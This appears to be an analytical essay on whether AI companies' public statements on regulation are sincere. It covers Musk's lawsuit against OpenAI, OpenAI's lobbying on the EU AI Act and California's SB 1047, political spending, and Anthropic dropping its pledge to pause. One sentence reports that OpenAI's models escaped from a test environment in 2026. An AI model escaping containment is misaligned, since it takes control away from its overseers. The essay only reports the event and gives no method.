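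Three weeks before the announcement, Musk had written to the founders that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google", and that he would publicly reduce his association with it unless they fixed things. The next day he told them that only Tesla could hope to rival Google. The conflict with Tesla was therefore a real reason for leaving, but he also left because he thought OpenAI would fail and he couldn't have it on his terms. OpenAI gave this fuller account in 2024, when it had become useful to do so. People often agree on a polite reason when somebody leaves, so this case is better evidence about public announcements than about either side's views on AI.

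The trial began in Oakland on 27 April 2026. On 18 May, the nine jurors deliberated for less than two hours and unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it at once and dismissed his claims. Fortune (2026) reports that Musk had asked the court to award $150 billion to a charitable trust rather than to himself, and to undo OpenAI's for-profit structure.

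Both sides drew more from the result than it supports. OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt said it confirmed that the lawsuit was a "hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor", according to Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. But Musk's missing a deadline isn't evidence of his motive. Musk announced an appeal and said there was no question that Altman and Brockman had stolen a charity, although the case had ended before jurors could consider whether the two men had broken any promises, as Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit* explains.

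The documents don't support the idea that Musk objected on principle to OpenAI making a profit. Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* reports that the judge, when she refused at an earlier stage to block the restructuring, called the emails about the founders' motives "highly suggestive" but also saw evidence that Musk had considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit himself. Musk testified that he understood the full extent of the change only in 2023. But on 6 March 2019, Altman had sent him a draft announcement of OpenAI's new "capped-profit" company, in which investors could earn a limited return.

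### OpenAI and the European AI Act

In his first email to Musk, Altman said their project would "aggressively support all regulation". He took much the same position in public on 16 May 2023, when he proposed to a Senate committee a federal agency that would license the most capable AI models and could revoke those licences. He also called for safety standards and independent audits.

A month later Billy Perrigo reported in TIME that OpenAI had lobbied the European Union (EU) to weaken its AI Act. His report drew on documents that the European Commission had released under freedom of information rules, so neither OpenAI nor a courtroom opponent had selected them. In a paper from September 2022, OpenAI argued that GPT-3, then its language model, was not in itself a high-risk system, though people could use it in high-risk ways. High-risk systems would face the Act's strictest duties. OpenAI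 also objected to an amendment that could have put systems like ChatGPT in that category. The version that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did not treat general-purpose models as inherently high-risk, though it did place some duties on their makers.

OpenAI told TIME that European policymakers had asked for its comments, that the draft had changed a lot since and that OpenAI supported the EU's aim of safe AI. It is quite possible that OpenAI changed its mind after writing the paper, which it did two months before releasing ChatGPT and eight months before Altman's testimony. Its models became much more capable between the paper and the testimony.

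In May 2023, eight days after asking the Senate to introduce AI licensing, Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI would try to comply with the AI Act but would stop operating in Europe if it couldn't. Two days later he said it had no plans to leave. That same week, he, Brockman and Sutskever had published a proposal for an international authority to inspect superintelligence projects. The proposal would not require licences or audits for models below a high threshold of ability.

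OpenAI's lobbying and public statements look more like a consistent preference than insincerity. OpenAI wanted strict rules for systems more powerful than any that existed, and light rules for the products it was already selling. That position makes sense for somebody who fears superintelligence and sees little danger in a chatbot. It also suits OpenAI's commercial interests, since the strict rules would apply to it only later. Distinguishing between these explanations would require seeing whether OpenAI still wanted licences once its own models approached the threshold.

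In May 2025, Altman told senators that requiring government approval before a company could release a powerful model would be disastrous for American leadership in AI. OpenAI's models were by then far more capable than in 2023, when he proposed licensing, so his reasons for it should have become stronger. He explained that the United States had to stay ahead of China. He may have honestly changed his mind, but China was already a competitor in 2023. The change is evidence that his original proposal was insincere, or at least that he didn't care much about it.

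### California's SB 1047

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that applied to AI models costing more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write and follow a plan for preventing disasters such as mass deaths or at least $500 million in damage, and allowed the state to sue those who didn't take reasonable care.

OpenAI opposed California's AI safety bill, SB 1047. On 21 August 2024, the company's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to the bill's author, Scott Wiener, that it would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that the federal government should handle national security risks. Wiener replied that the letter did not criticise any provision of the bill. He agreed that Congress should ideally act but doubted that it would.

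Two former OpenAI researchers, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, publicly accused Altman of inconsistency, writing that he had repeatedly called for regulation but opposed it when it was actually proposed. OpenAI said they had mischaracterised its position, and it had supported several federal bills. But those bills mostly dealt with research and voluntary standards, and wouldn't have imposed comparable duties on OpenAI.

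Kwon's preference for federal law is reasonable, because fifty different sets of rules would be a nuisance. But in the same month OpenAI supported AB 3211, a California bill that would have required labels on AI-generated content. A defender could say that labels have nothing to do with national security, but a company that supports a cheap state law and opposes an expensive one may be objecting to the expense. A federal bill with the same duties as SB 1047 would have been the best test, but Congress had no such bill close to passing.

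Anthropic instead offered in July to support the bill if legislators removed the state's power to penalise companies before any harm had occurred and dropped plans for a new regulator. Wiener accepted many of its proposals. On 21 August Dario Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits now probably outweighed its costs, though he wasn't certain. Critics thought Anthropic was weakening a safety bill despite presenting itself as a safety company. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew which safety practices worked, so the law should hold companies responsible for results instead of prescribing methods. It stated the same preference in public and in its letters to lawmakers, so insincerity is unlikely, but the preference also suited Anthropic as a company that would have to obey the law.

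More than 100 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI asked Newsom to sign the bill. They argued that companies could reasonably test whether their models might cause severe harm. So OpenAI's opposition wasn't the view of everyone who worked there. The signatories were still a small fraction of the industry's staff, and far fewer than the 1,300 who signed the letter on pacing in July 2026. Surveys suggest that many AI researchers favour regulation in general, but they don't show how many would have supported this bill.

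Musk also backed the bill. He had been calling for AI regulation for years, and the bill would have burdened xAI as well as OpenAI. Both facts count against the charge, which his critics might make, that he was trying to burden OpenAI. Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024.

### Money and bills in 2025 and 2026

In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to shield AI companies from state laws if they worked voluntarily with the federal government. The proposal would have replaced binding state rules with cooperation, which is hard to reconcile with Altman's 2023 testimony but much more consistent with the company's letter on SB 1047. OpenAI and Anthropic then took different positions on most of the major proposals.

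| Proposal | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the Senate rejected 99 to 1 in July 2025 | Had asked the White House to override state laws | Amodei opposed it in the New York Times |
| SB 53, a California law of 2025 that makes companies publish their safety plans | Asked California to accept compliance with federal or European arrangements instead | Endorsed it three weeks before Newsom signed it |
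| New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, which requires safety plans and incident reports | Expressed support, but wanted a federal law | Expressed support, but wanted a federal law |

In August 2025, Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz helped launch Leading the Future, a network of political committees with more than $100 million to spend. It supports a single national framework for AI and opposes state laws that it thinks would slow the industry. Its first target was Alex Bores, a congressional candidate who had sponsored the RAISE Act. Brockman and his wife also gave $25 million to a group supporting President Trump. He has said he donates to advance the mission of making AI benefit humanity. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger rules for AI.

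OpenAI expressed support for the RAISE Act while its president, Greg Brockman, was helping to pay for a campaign against the law's sponsor. Brockman was spending his own money, and the company may not share his views. But he isn't an ordinary employee, and legislators deciding whether to sponsor the next bill will notice the campaign more than the company's statement. No document like his 2017 notes has become public to show how he and Altman discussed the campaign.

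Anthropic's donation may also be self-interested, because strict rules might hurt smaller competitors and strengthen its reputation for safety. But the laws it endorsed mostly apply to the largest developers, including Anthropic. They also require little that it wasn't already doing, so it gave up less by endorsing them than by donating. Its response to a bill that would require something new is a better test of its motives. Its leaked alternative to the FRONTIER Act suggests that Anthropic, too, will accept only so much regulation, unless it only doubted that the stronger bill would pass.

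On 9 September 2026, OpenAI called for mandatory national rules on AI safety, according to Reuters, two months after its models had escaped from a test environment and the day after Jacob Coxon's resignation. The escape gave OpenAI a good reason to change its mind about voluntary cooperation. It also made legislation more likely, and if OpenAI expected legislation, it had an interest in helping to write it.

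The call for national rules is consistent with what OpenAI has wanted since 2024 if those rules would replace state ones. OpenAI would show a change of mind by supporting a bill that requires outside tests before release and lets an agency block a model, which is close to what Altman called disastrous in 2025. It could also show one by accepting such a bill even if it left state laws in place. If it supports only bills that abolish state rules and add few federal duties, its position hasn't changed much.

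### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which promised to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind their abilities. The promise helped set the company apart from its competitors. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped the promise. Under the new version of the policy, the company would consider a delay only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

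Anthropic's stated reason is that no one would be safer if it alone stopped. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral promises no longer made sense when AI was advancing so rapidly and competitors were racing ahead. The company also said that governments had not introduced the rules it had hoped for, and that no company could meet some of the strongest safety requirements alone. In place of the pledge, it promised regular reports on its models' risks and a public list of safety goals.

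Critics think Anthropic made a promise that was easy to keep at the time and dropped it as soon as keeping it became difficult. They can point out that twelve days before dropping it, the company had raised $30 billion from investors, who would not have welcomed a pause. In the same month, the company could no longer use its automated tests to rule out dangerous abilities in Claude Opus 4.6, which made a pause more likely.

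The timing also fits Anthropic's account, because a company that honestly believed a lone pause was useless would have had little reason to say so until a pause became likely. Chris Painter of METR gave TIME a less flattering explanation that doesn't involve greed. He said methods for measuring and reducing the risks hadn't kept up with the technology.

The fact that competitors would carry on is not enough to support Anthropic's argument. Suppose three companies each have an independent 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The total risk is 1 − 0.98³, or about 5.9 percent. If one pauses and the others carry on as before, the risk falls to about 4 percent. Pausing alone would fail to reduce the total risk only if it made the other two companies more dangerous, for example because they no longer had a careful competitor to copy. Their risk would have to rise from 2 to about 3 percent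 each to cancel out the benefit. Anthropic could argue publicly that this would happen, using evidence of how often other companies have copied its safeguards.

Anthropic announced the change openly, so the record doesn't show it saying one thing and doing another in 2026. It is harder to tell whether the company meant the promise in 2023. In an October 2024 revision, Anthropic reserved the right to lower its safeguards if a competitor reached the same dangerous level of ability without equivalent protection, as long as Anthropic admitted the risk and pressed the government to act. So the company was worried about competitors 16 months before it dropped the pledge, when its valuation was a small fraction of what it later became. This makes it less likely that Anthropic invented the argument about competitors for its investors in 2026, and somewhat more likely that its leaders had never felt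 fully bound by the original promise.

Internal messages from 2023 would be the best evidence of whether Anthropic's leaders meant their pledge to pause. The pledge was insincere if they told one another that they would never do it. If they planned for a pause, for instance by working out how the company would survive six months without a new model, they meant it and later changed their minds. No lawsuit has yet made such messages public. People who joined Anthropic because of the pledge could say what managers told them about it when they were hired.

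Anthropic's future conduct can also provide evidence. If it opposes a pause only because it would be pausing alone, it should support a law requiring every company to pause under the conditions in its original policy. It should also be willing to let an outsider judge whether it has a significant lead, because a company that wants to keep training can always find a competitor close behind.
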